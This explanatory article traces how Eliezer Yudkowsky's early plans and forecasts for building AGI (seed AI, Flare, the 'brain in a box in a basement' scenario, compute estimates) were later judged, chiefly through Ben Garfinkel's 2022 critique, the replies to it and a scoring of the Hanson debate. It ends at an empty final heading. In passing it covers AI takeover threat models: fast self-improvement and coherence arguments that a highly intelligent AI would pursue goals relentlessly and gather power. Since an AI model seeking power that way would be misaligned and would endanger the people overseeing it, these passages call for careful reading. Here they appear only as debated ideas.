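# How Yudkowsky's early predictions about building AGI have been judged

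## What Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute expected

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence who, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did more than anyone else to spread the worry that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI is best known for its warnings, but its founders originally set out to build their own artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most kinds of intellectual work as well as a person. Between about 2000 and 2013 Yudkowsky wrote at length about how a team would do this, when it would happen, and how many people and computers it would take. Readers have since gone back to those texts to judge how far to trust his later warnings.

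In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) called the creation of a smarter-than-human mind the Singularity. He was in a hurry to reach it before nanotechnology arrived, because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to kill everyone.

### Seed AI

That mind was to grow out of a "seed AI", which Yudkowsky defined in a 1999 mailing-list message as a program that understands its own source code and rewrites it to become more intelligent. The program then uses the added intelligence to rewrite itself again, and so on until it runs out of hardware or becomes able to create nanotechnology.

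In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued at greater length that people would first have to find out what general intelligence is made of. He thought AI researchers suffered from "physics envy" because they kept looking for one simple process that would explain everything, whereas he saw intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He compared its parts to organs, each doing an internal job the others depend on, and sorted them into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The paper mentions neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that training adjusts) as one of several off-the-shelf tools. He thought they might help in the early stages, but he did not regard them as a substitute for the whole system.

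Next the programmers build crude versions of all the parts and get them working together. This would produce a "complete but imbecilic mind", and self-improvement can begin only once that exists. At first the AI only speeds up code without changing its purpose, as an optimizing compiler does. Later it understands a few of its own components and improves them, using simple measures that the programmers supply. Then it does much of the work while the programmers provide nearly all the creativity. After that it makes the same kinds of improvements as they do, but less well. The list of stages ends there, but Yudkowsky named the obvious next step, in which the AI matches and then surpasses its programmers.

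Yudkowsky thought an AI might beat people at programming well before it matched them at anything else, if the team could give it a built-in sense for code. Humans have no sense organ for code, so in his view a human programmer resembles a blind painter placing one pixel at a time.

The argument for runaway self-improvement rests on a distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Evolution improved our ancestors, and humans have improved their stock of knowledge, but both are weak forms because the process making the improvements stayed roughly constant. A seed AI's self-improvement would be strong because it would improve the system making the improvements. The process would continue only if each gain made enough further gains possible, which Yudkowsky compared to the spacing of dominoes. He wrote that "we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is ...". He also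 denied that self-improvement was a shortcut, since a team would have to build some real intelligence into the machine before self-improvement could do much.

### From a planetary network to a small cluster

Yudkowsky very quickly lowered his estimate of the resources needed to build AGI. In October 1999, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) sketched a hoped-for timeline in which the institute would test its AI in July 2007 on the spare processor time of the entire planet. A few months later, *The Plan to Singularity* still called for an industry-wide effort, because Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. Volunteers would develop the core architecture as open-source software, companies would make money from it by selling programming tools, and the institute would pay for the final stage of the work. His target date was 2010, though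 he would have preferred 2005.

In May 2000 Yudkowsky put a new design document online and told a mailing list, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky 2000, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*). After the institute opened that July, he added a note to the plan declaring much of it obsolete. He wrote that the AI industry might be unnecessary, because a better understanding of seed AI might let a private research team do the job with fewer resources. He kept the old strategy as a fallback.

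By January 2001 a member of the list had noticed that the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2025 to 2008, and wondered why it had moved again. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that he had stopped imagining the whole human race pooling its computers, having "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude, which would bring his earlier figure of 10^17 operations a second down to 10^13 or 10^14. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in one huge parallel step what a fast chip can do in a sequence of small ones. On this view, much of the brain's apparent power only makes up for the slowness of its parts.

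Another member, Samantha Atkins, asked to see the project plan, the funding and the staff. Yudkowsky answered the next day, "I said I thought I knew how to do it," and added that he had not said he had written it down. He said the remaining steps were to get tax-exempt status, work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start, raise money, and find and hire the engineers.

Yudkowsky gave his best-known date the same year, when he wrote that the AI in its final stage would surpass human ability sometime between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes the line in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) and interprets it as a belief about what Yudkowsky's own small team could do.

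### Flare and the search for brilliant programmers

In the summer of 2001 the institute launched a project, led by the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, to create a programming language called Flare. The foreword to the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001), headed "Earth needs Flare", promises solutions to problems that no other language could realistically handle. The technical idea behind this sales pitch was that a Flare program, its data and ideally its running state would all share one format, a labelled tree, and that anyone could attach notes to any branch without breaking the rest. An AI could then read the notes on a piece of its own code to learn what it was for, change the code, check that the change broke no declared rule, and time the result against a test. It could begin improving itself without first having to understand raw machine instructions.

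The institute saw the language as only a tool. According to the same document, at least nine-tenths of self-improving AI was cognitive science. On the project's home page, the Singularity Institute (2001) hoped for a first line of code in late August and expected to write its AI prototype in Python if Flare was late. That August, in *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the first two goals for the AI itself. Its parts should first work separately and then together produce "a single choreographed thought". By "choreographed" he meant that people would have worked out beforehand exactly how the thought would happen.

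*Levels of Organization* set out the theory behind this programme, and at the end of it Yudkowsky announced that he would test the theory by trying to build a mind as soon as the institute found the money. By 2005 he had moved on to a successor theory that he described as considerably deeper, and was looking for people to implement it. According to the recruiting text, "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", a project can trade theory, time, headcount and talent against each other. A deeper theory saves time and may allow a smaller team, "But those few people will have to be brilliant" (quoted by Garfinkel). Some people who had understood the 2002 paper on first reading still fell short of the standard. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, said that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote the paper, though he still thought it a decent hypothesis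 about human intelligence.

### A brain in a box in a basement

The fullest picture of how Yudkowsky expected AGI to arrive comes from his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. It began on a shared blog in 2008, continued in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They argued about "FOOM", Yudkowsky's word for one AI becoming far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours.

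Yudkowsky called the scenario he had in mind "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed from someone else. In this scenario, a programming team much like the AGI projects of the day comes up with "some new deep insights" and combines them with other scientists' published work. The team works in its basement for a while and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which leads to an intelligence explosion.

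Yudkowsky expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", although he could not rule out a large agency using huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". Hanson instead emphasized "vast mental content and computational resources". He thought that a capable mind would need to know an enormous amount, and that new designs deserved little of the credit for recent successes. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the blogger 1a3orn, collects the relevant passages from the book.

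AI has developed differently from what Yudkowsky and the Institute expected. The strongest AI systems today are general-purpose neural networks, above all large language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Large companies train them at great cost on vast amounts of data, and their developers do not fully understand how the trained networks produce answers. 1a3orn follows the usual view that this shift began in 2012, when the makers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, trained it on graphics chips, which let them make it far bigger than earlier networks. From then until 2020, the computation used in training runs doubled about every six months. The field also largely converged on a single network design, the transformer.

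### Four questions inside one prediction

The basement scenario bundles together several claims, and each can be right or wrong without the others.

- Do the builders understand the design, or does training produce something opaque? Yudkowsky's "choreographed" thought is about as far towards understanding as anyone could go. Training a network means specifying a learning process and then taking what comes out of it.
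- Does it take little compute or a lot? His figures went from the spare capacity of the planet in 1999 to a cluster in 2001 and a desktop in the Hanson debate. The last of these concerns running a human-level mind, which is a different quantity from the computation needed to create one.
- Does one small team get there, or a whole industry? The recruiting text and the basement scenario both have a small team. *The Plan to Singularity* had an industry.
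- Do a few insights make the difference, or many small improvements? This is the hardest of the four to pin on him, since in 2002 he was insisting that intelligence has no simple core. The basement team, however, starts from everything other scientists have published and has to add only the missing pieces.

*The Plan to Singularity* combined a carefully designed architecture with thousands of outside contributors, so expecting AGI to need careful design does not have to mean expecting a small group to build it. Likewise, a small group with one excellent idea might find that the idea works only in a very large data centre.

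### Plans and forecasts

Many of these texts are plans, which can fail because the money never comes or the staff leave, whereas a prediction about how AGI will be built can be false even if the person making it never tries to build anything. Yudkowsky made this distinction himself in January 2000, when he described his timeline as "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it". He said the 2010 target was a deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not the most likely date. A few months earlier, in *Re: Singularity?*, he had given both a prediction and a goal. He guessed 2020 for AI researchers working without him in charge, and said he would like to have it done in 2005.

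In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), his book-length treatment of how to make an AI benevolent, Yudkowsky pictured an extremely fast takeoff by a single seed AI, partly because "I think it's actually the most likely scenario". This was a forecast, and so was the basement scenario, which he introduced as a picture of how things were "likely to go down". The book's other assumptions about speed could be read as safety margins. Someone cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's revenue would assume half the expected traffic, while someone cautiously engineering the bridge would assume ten times as much. By the same reasoning, a designer should prepare for an AI that becomes superintelligent within hours, however unlikely that is.

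The 2001 date was partly a prediction about the world and partly a statement about Yudkowsky's own plan. He told the list that it could safely rely on the Singularity having happened by 2025, but his main reason for the earlier date was that he now knew how to build AGI himself. If the institute never raised the money, the missed date would be weak evidence about whether the design would have worked. But the plan also assumed, among other things, that a modest cluster was powerful enough and that the theory was nearly complete, and those beliefs could be wrong regardless of funding.

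Yudkowsky also preferred an understood design partly because of his views on what ought to be built. In *Levels of Organization* he conceded that a system might in theory bootstrap itself to intelligence without any general understanding to begin with, since evolution had produced intelligence that way. He found this disturbing because he could think of no way to bring such a system within human morality.

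## Garfinkel's list of failed predictions and the replies to it

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, usually called "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive the arrival of AGI. He meant this seriously, despite publishing it on April Fools' Day. He still wanted people to keep improving the odds of survival, however small, and to stop fooling themselves about how good the odds were. The essay alarmed many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety.

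Garfinkel thought the alarm had more to do with who had written the essay than with its arguments. He later said that it contained no important new arguments and that he could not imagine it having nearly as much effect under another name. On 19 June he published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the movement's online forum. He accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and that the risk deserved very serious attention. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent. But he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject.

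Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, disputed this account of the essay's influence because Yudkowsky had explained his reasons at great length in conversations published a few months earlier. Another commenter doubted that many of the alarmed readers had finished reading those conversations.

Garfinkel supported his thesis with six examples, which he called "cherry-picked". He wrote that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better, that he had not properly read some of the texts, and that there was about an even chance he would want to correct something. He normally disapproves of cherry-picking, but he hoped it was fair for someone who is already so highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. The most detailed reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and went through the list one example at a time.

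### Nanotechnology by 2010

The oldest example comes from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about 20. He guessed that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He recalled a trend line that reached atomic precision in about 2035, but set it aside because laboratories could already position single atoms. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, was by then suggesting 2013. Yudkowsky thought deliberate misuse of the technology was virtually certain, and that humanity would either create superintelligence or wipe itself out.

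Garfinkel considered this relevant because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current beliefs about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky had thought hard about a new technology, organised his working life around it, and believed it was far more likely to kill everyone soon than other people did.

Habryka replied that this was like digging up someone's old high-school essays. He said that at school he had believed the economy would collapse because the United States was building a global surveillance state, and that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in any given year. A reader objected that a 20-year-old is normally well into university, and Habryka explained that he had been thinking of the German system, in which he was still at school at 19. Bensinger added that Yudkowsky had written most of the essay at 17.

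Garfinkel rejected the comparison because very few teenagers start an organisation to deal with the danger they have written about. Bensinger agreed that this was unusual but thought it was to Yudkowsky's credit, because acting on a strange belief is better than holding it and doing nothing. He may be right about Yudkowsky's character, but a person can act admirably on a bad forecast, so this doesn't show that the forecast was good.

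Bensinger's better defence was that Yudkowsky's date was only a few years earlier than Drexler's, and that "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" could mean that somebody would misuse the technology, not that everyone would die. Bensinger still counted the date as a miss, and as evidence that Yudkowsky may expect technologies too early.

One reader wondered whether survival can count against a prediction of doom, since nobody would be left to record that it had come true. Another replied with a thought experiment in which a friend is 99 per cent sure that a device in the room is a bomb with an even chance of going off each minute. If it has not gone off after twelve hours, you should doubt the friend. The first reader conceded the point. The question hardly matters here, because 2010 was the predicted date for the technology, which clearly did not arrive by then.

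### The small team and the disavowal

The other clear failure on Garfinkel's list is the 2001 forecast that Yudkowsky's own team would probably succeed by about 2010, along with Flare and the technical papers behind the plan. Habryka pointed out that the next sentence in the source calls the date "only a guess" and says it depends heavily on funding. He read the full range, 2005 to 2020, as something like a 70 per cent interval rather than a 90 per cent one. He did not think 2020 was a crazy guess to make in 2000, since chips and the field might have advanced faster than they did.

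Bensinger conceded more. He did not blame Yudkowsky for trying at 21, but said that to the extent that Yudkowsky thought the institute's very first idea was likely to work, the belief was "very dumb" and the criticism was fair.

Habryka also made a more general defence, that Yudkowsky had disowned this whole period. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. A commenter replied that disavowing an opinion doesn't erase a bad prediction from someone's track record. Habryka still thought the disavowal mattered, because he believed everyone would trust Yudkowsky less if he had blamed the failed prediction on bad luck and said he would make it again.

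Both have a point, since a retracted prediction still counts as a miss, but the retraction can change what the miss implies about the next forecast. The disavowal also covers less than Habryka's argument needed. Garfinkel's evidence for the small-team plan includes the recruiting text about "brilliant" programmers, which shows that Yudkowsky still held the plan in about 2005, when he was in his mid-twenties.

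### Examples without a result

Garfinkel labelled the next three examples "somewhat disputable". One is the basement scenario, which he thought would very likely turn out wrong and Habryka thought was approximately right.

Garfinkel also lists the confidence Yudkowsky placed in his early arguments for AI risk. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought the arguments of the time had gaps too large to support that estimate, mainly because they assumed that AI would surpass human ability very suddenly. Many researchers have since become less convinced of that assumption. Habryka, who himself put the chance of doom above 50 per cent, thought Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident. He also denied that the arguments needed a sudden takeoff, saying it made little difference to them whether AI took a week or four years to far surpass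 humans.

Garfinkel replied by citing a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, in which Yudkowsky had listed rapid gains in capability among the premises of his case. He also cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which spends two chapters on fast takeoff and its consequences before discussing an AI's goals. Habryka then agreed that a takeoff lasting between a week and ten years was a core premise, so much of the disagreement had been about what counts as fast.

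The remaining example is coherence arguments, which start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that if an agent's choices between gambles obey a few rules of consistency, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the average value of some score, called utility. Some people concluded that any very intelligent AI would pursue a goal relentlessly, and would gather power and resources on the way. Critics object that some such score can fit almost any behaviour, so the theorem alone predicts very little. Yudkowsky had put a coherence argument at the front of a 2016 introduction to AI risk, and Garfinkel took this as a sign that Yudkowsky overrated the argument.

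Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written one of the critiques Garfinkel relied on, joined the thread to narrow his criticism. He rejected the argument that goes straight from "intelligent" to "maximises utility" and then to doom. He was more sympathetic to a second argument, that people build AIs to get things done, that such AIs will probably have separate beliefs and goals, and that bad goals would then be disastrous. Shah thought Yudkowsky's talk would lead most listeners to the first argument, but that someone with the second in mind might have given the same talk in a hurry. Habryka, who had spent more than five hours looking into the matter, did not think anyone at MIRI had argued for the first.

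None of these three examples has a result that both sides accept. Paul Christiano, another leading AI safety researcher, raised this objection when a commenter wanted to add Yudkowsky's great confidence in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics to the list. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident about it, but he did not see it as a matter of track record, because nothing had happened since that could settle the question. The same is true of the coherence arguments and, mostly, of the early case for AI risk, so whether readers count them as misses will depend on how strong they already find the arguments.

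### Has he learned from the misses?

Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the earlier failures into account. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had retracted the old predictions many times, and that he could hardly admit to errors on the disputed questions because he still believed he was right about them.

As evidence, Habryka quoted a dialogue in which Yudkowsky makes fun of his younger self, "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass humanity and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky blames bad thought processes for the dates. In his defense, he says that almost nobody in 1999 attached probabilities to such forecasts, and he gives his younger self credit for being wrong plainly enough to notice it. Another commenter thought the 2020 date was a good forecast, because AGI now looked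 likely to arrive in the 2020s and almost everyone else in 1999 would have given that next to no chance.

Bensinger pointed to a series of essays, about 20,000 words long, with titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". Garfinkel knew the essays. He read them as an explanation of why Yudkowsky took so long to see that AGI could be dangerous, in which Yudkowsky mainly faults his old plan for ignoring the problem of making the AI safe. Garfinkel wanted a statement that Yudkowsky had spent years expecting extinction from nanotechnology, had been wrong, and had changed how he forecasts extinction from AI as a result. Yudkowsky does not seem to have joined the thread. The passages his defenders cited show that he noticed his mistakes, but they contain very little about how those mistakes changed his later forecasts.

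### Original thinkers and good forecasters

Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, thought Garfinkel was using the wrong test. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident and that many people relied on him too heavily, but he called Garfinkel's central claim "transparently false". The version he quoted compared Yudkowsky with anyone who "seems smart" and has spent "a reasonable amount of time" on the subject, which is a lower bar than the post now sets. Ngo considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who makes big claims, and that most people with cleaner records had never made one, often because they had not come up with the early ideas.

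Ngo wanted people to use deference mainly to decide which ideas to take seriously. He also worried that lists like Garfinkel's would favour people who adjust their views towards everyone else's before reporting them, over people who report what they personally conclude from the arguments. Adjusting makes for a more respectable record, but if everyone copies the people who do it, they are deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and the original thinkers lose their influence.

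The writer Gwern Branwen added that most of the organisations whose researchers now hold milder views would not exist without Yudkowsky, so the fact that opinion had moved towards him should count in his favour. Garfinkel granted that this was a real achievement but did not think it made Yudkowsky's numbers reliable. He imagined someone who in 2020 puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50 per cent. Russia then invades Ukraine, and other people raise their estimates, though not to anywhere near 50. The early warning could contain a valuable insight and 50 per cent could still be far too high. Garfinkel argued that by 2022 most people in the movement already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of disaster was closer to 5 per cent or 99.

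### A factor of two or a factor of thousands

Shah agreed with Garfinkel that the numbers matter, at least to people who have to make decisions now. Ngo replied that they seldom matter much. If Yudkowsky says 90 per cent when the right answer is 45, that is a terrible error for a forecaster, but it changes the estimated value of a grant by a factor of two. In a field as uncertain as AI safety, a difference of that size rarely changes whether the grant should be made.

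Shah's counterexample was the choice between spending money on AI and on preventing pandemics that could end humanity. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing such a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, so the work is worth a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be. Shah put the chance of doom below 50 per cent. At that level the work would keep more than half its value, which is more than 5,000 times its value at 99.99 per cent.

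He got the 99.99 per cent figure second-hand. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's considered view was less extreme, and another commenter guessed about 95 per cent. If the figure were 95 per cent, the gap would shrink from a factor of 5,000 to a factor of about ten.

Ngo worked through another of Shah's examples, an organisation devoted to fixing Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. He assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few key claims behind that research were true. Say Yudkowsky thinks this 90 per cent likely and Ngo 10 per cent. A donor who trusts only Yudkowsky will value the organisation nine times as highly as one who trusts only Ngo. Ngo thought the realistic choice was much narrower. If all other researchers share his view, a donor who gives Yudkowsky no special weight uses a probability of about 0.1. A more deferential donor might halve Yudkowsky's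 90 per cent to correct for overconfidence and then give the result 30 per cent of the weight:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

This is about twice as much. Shah thought this method was a crazy way to estimate value. By the same method, if one person thinks the supporters of deworming programmes are 70 per cent likely to be right and another thinks 50 per cent, their estimates of deworming's value can differ only by a factor of 1.4, however much good it might do.

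Ngo and Shah got such different answers because Ngo held the benefit fixed and varied only its probability, while Shah let the benefit itself vary. Ngo also blended the opinions before comparing them, whereas Shah compared Yudkowsky's undiluted view with his own. Blending greatly changes the result in the pandemic case. If Yudkowsky's 99.99 per cent estimate of the risk from AI gets a weight of 30 per cent and a 50 per cent estimate gets the rest, the chance of surviving AI is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.35. Pandemic work is then worth 30 per cent less than it would be on the 50 per cent view alone, rather than thousands of times less.

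Averaging does not limit the effect of very high estimates in the same way. If a person with 30 per cent of the weight thinks a project is worth a thousand times what everyone else thinks, the average is still about 300 times everyone else's estimate. Ngo avoided this by merging whole plans, one for each worldview, instead of averaging answers to single questions. He wanted the plans merged through a kind of negotiation in which each worldview gets priority on the issues most important to it. Yudkowsky's worldview would get a share of the time spent training promising researchers, but not all the pandemic money. A worldview with a tenth of the influence would get roughly a tenth of the resources, however high the stakes it implies.

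Shah accepted that most of his figures did not apply to this model. But he pointed out that the model still needs a weight for each person, and that cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of all the resources. Garfinkel's post was about this weight. Ngo replied that people in AI safety already had more money than they knew how to spend, so the shift would matter less there. Shah answered that the shift would also change what newcomers read and how the movement used its political influence.

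Shah and Ngo never agreed on how to weigh the evidence. Shah roughly scored each kind out of ten for how easy it is to check and how useful it is for showing whose advice will do good in future. A person's stated beliefs got 5 for ease and 3 for usefulness, while the results of their past advice got 1 for ease and 7 for usefulness. Shah gave a coherent worldview 2 for usefulness, but Ngo thought it deserved 5 and that calibrated probabilities deserved at most 2.

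By Shah's assessment, Garfinkel collected a kind of evidence that is weak but can be obtained. It is most useful to readers who mostly accepted Yudkowsky's probabilities, and Shah thought Garfinkel was writing for them. Readers who had already discounted the probabilities and used Yudkowsky as a source of ideas need to change their views much less.

### Garfinkel's second thoughts

Garfinkel later posted a long comment on what he had got right and wrong. He conceded that his main claim was "importantly under-supported", because he had listed reasons for and against trusting Yudkowsky and declared that they at least cancelled out, without doing much to weigh them. He thought he should have either defended the claim properly or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also said he would have added caveats to the coherence example or dropped it. He clarified that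 on takeoff he was criticising only the high confidence people had in it in the 2000s.

Garfinkel also explained where the examples came from. A few years earlier, he had read many old papers, blog posts and mailing-list threads, and had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. When he started writing, he used the first examples that came to mind. He then realised he could not show they were representative and did not want to spend time on a full count, so he called them cherry-picked. Habryka noticed that Garfinkel still wrote "each stage of his career" in this comment, although the two clear failures both come from the same early stage.

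Garfinkel still thought that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public, and that being early to an idea does not make someone the best judge of it. He also thought Yudkowsky's good influence on the world was irrelevant to how far anyone should defer to him. He argued that if Yudkowsky had published nothing and a freak magnetic storm had planted the same ideas in his readers' heads, Yudkowsky's beliefs would be just as accurate. A commenter replied that the choice to publish is evidence, because it shows that Yudkowsky correctly judged which ideas were important.

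Another reader compared the post to hiring an investigator to find every bad thing done by Alice, a woman with a reputation for being very good. The investigator will certainly find something. Whether you should think less of Alice depends on how hard the investigator looked and how much you expected to turn up, and a short list might even improve your opinion of her. Similarly, Garfinkel's examples should surprise someone who believed that Yudkowsky had almost always seen the future of technology clearly. But they can't be used to work out how often he is right, because Garfinkel did not count the successes. They also can't establish the post's thesis, which compares Yudkowsky with other people who have studied AI risk, because there is no similar list for any of them. Such a list would be hard to make, since few of them were publishing predictions this bold in 1999.

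## Scoring the debates with Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano

A month before Garfinkel's post, the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022) made almost the opposite complaint in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, that Yudkowsky rarely said anything people could score. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 wanted forecasters to publish their predictions in advance, word them clearly enough that people would agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck.

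Yudkowsky had been mocking the users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, for being slow to move their AGI forecasts earlier, but he had posted no forecasts there himself. He answered in the comments that he had made a successful prediction. In April 2022, after the site's expected date had moved about five years closer, he had asked what the forecast would look like in three more years, which implied that it would move again, and it did within a month. Another commenter replied that most Metaculus users would have predicted the same, because the dates jumped around so much. On one of the site's AGI questions, the expected date was 2036 in July 2022, 2043 in September and 2038 later.

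Yudkowsky had also said that he came off better than Hanson in their debate, judging by what happened afterwards. Jotto999 did not count this opinion because Yudkowsky formed it in hindsight.

For *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), 1a3orn went through the roughly 700 pages of the debate looking for claims on which the two men differed and on which strong evidence had since come in. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Yudkowsky or to someone who believed Hanson. Sticking to one text makes cherry-picking harder, and Hanson provides a standard of comparison, which Garfinkel's list lacked.

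This is still far from a proper forecasting record. Zack M. Davis, commenting on Jotto999's post, had already warned that people can convince themselves that events fit their views almost as easily as they convinced themselves of those views.

### Cyc and brain emulation

Yudkowsky's clearest win is on Cyc, a project that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started to give computers a large store of knowledge. Its staff write facts by hand in a logical language, for instance that Bob is an engineer, and a program draws conclusions from them. Hanson thought that AIs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge, and that serious AI developers would want to import Cyc's.

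Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He suggested replacing every English name in an AI's database with a random string and seeing what the AI could still do. A chess computer would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with a little arithmetic and logic and no knowledge of the real world.

Davis found a passage in which Hanson predicted that AIs would be able to use Cyc long before they could use random human writing. Modern language models learn from ordinary text and don't need Cyc. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. One of 1a3orn's readers thought this should have counted for more, because someone who shared Hanson's admiration for Cyc would hardly have expected deep learning to work at all.

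1a3orn also judged that Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on whether AI would come before whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer. Hanson thought emulation was more likely to come first, but emulation looks about as distant as it did in 2008, while AI has advanced enormously. This is a much smaller win than the one on Cyc, because Hanson favored emulation only slightly and both men gave very wide ranges of dates.

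### Sharing between AIs

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about sharing between AI projects because it affects whether one AI can get far ahead of all the others. If AIs can easily trade what they have learned, or if one project's improvements soon reach its rivals, growth will spread across the economy. Otherwise, the leader keeps its gains and can use them to make more.

Yudkowsky expected that even AIs with the same design would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it, and neither could easily read the other's. He also thought that an AI's improvements to its own code would be of little use to an AI with different code. Hanson replied that, in the history of technology, inventors first try many designs, such as steam-powered cars, and then settle on one that everybody comes to see as obvious, after which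 sharing becomes much easier.

1a3orn scored both questions for Hanson. AI developers did settle on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. They also reuse one network's internal representations in another. They can even average the weights of two image generators that started as the same network and get a sensible blend.

Several readers disagreed about the trading of knowledge, pointing out that averaging networks works only if they share their early training, which most large language models don't. One thought Hanson's view made it very surprising that companies mostly discard their old systems and train new ones from scratch. Another replied that hobbyists were already passing on GPT-4's knowledge by training smaller models on text it had written.

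That practice, called distillation, is now common, and it lets a company copy much of what a rival's model can do without being able to read anything inside it. Yudkowsky was mostly right that the insides of AI systems are hard to trade, but he relied on this to keep the leader's gains from reaching rivals, and distillation spreads them anyway. Hanson's win on shared designs is hard to dispute. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had not been talking about researchers improving transformers, and he did write about an AI rewriting itself. But he based the argument partly on the fact that AGI projects in 2008 all had incompatible designs, which soon stopped being true.

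### Compute

1a3orn's most important judgement is about compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI. Yudkowsky estimated that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 or even a 1996 desktop, and he thought a superintelligence could design one to run on something substantially smaller. He expected better algorithms to matter more than bigger or faster machines throughout an intelligence explosion, and he made a point of criticising futurists who waited for computers to match the brain.

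He drew some of this from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thought this "tells us very little", because most of the difference between the species was almost certainly in the algorithms. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman later gave him some evidence against this view. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6, so a brain with ten times the neurons weighs about 40 times as much. In primates the power is about 1.1, so the same increase makes the brain only about 13 times heavier. At the primate rate, a brain four times as heavy has about three and a half times as many neurons. Evolution therefore gave humans a lot of extra hardware, though this doesn't show how much of our advantage came from it.

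Hanson said less about compute, but his claims have held up well. He wrote that AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. This describes the deep learning boom fairly well, and the boom would have surprised anyone who had relied on Yudkowsky's view. Even Keen Technologies, a startup that tries to use little compute, needs machines that 1a3orn estimated would each have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008.

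Some readers thought 1a3orn was too hard on Yudkowsky. One guessed that if modern AI papers had been sent back to 2008 without modern chips, researchers would have got pretty far with the computers they had. That may be true, but cheap computing also made it easier to run the experiments behind those papers. Another reader pointed out that a good language model can run on a laptop, even though training it takes a huge amount of compute. 1a3orn replied that the models that fit on a laptop were much dumber than the best ones and could not keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind on a far weaker machine.

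The laptop does show why the desktop estimate is hard to refute. The estimate is about the best program anyone could write, and failing to find such a program doesn't prove that none exists. But Yudkowsky's view was a poor guide to what building powerful AI would take. That judgement looks even safer now than in 2023, because companies have kept building bigger data centres.

### What Moravec predicted

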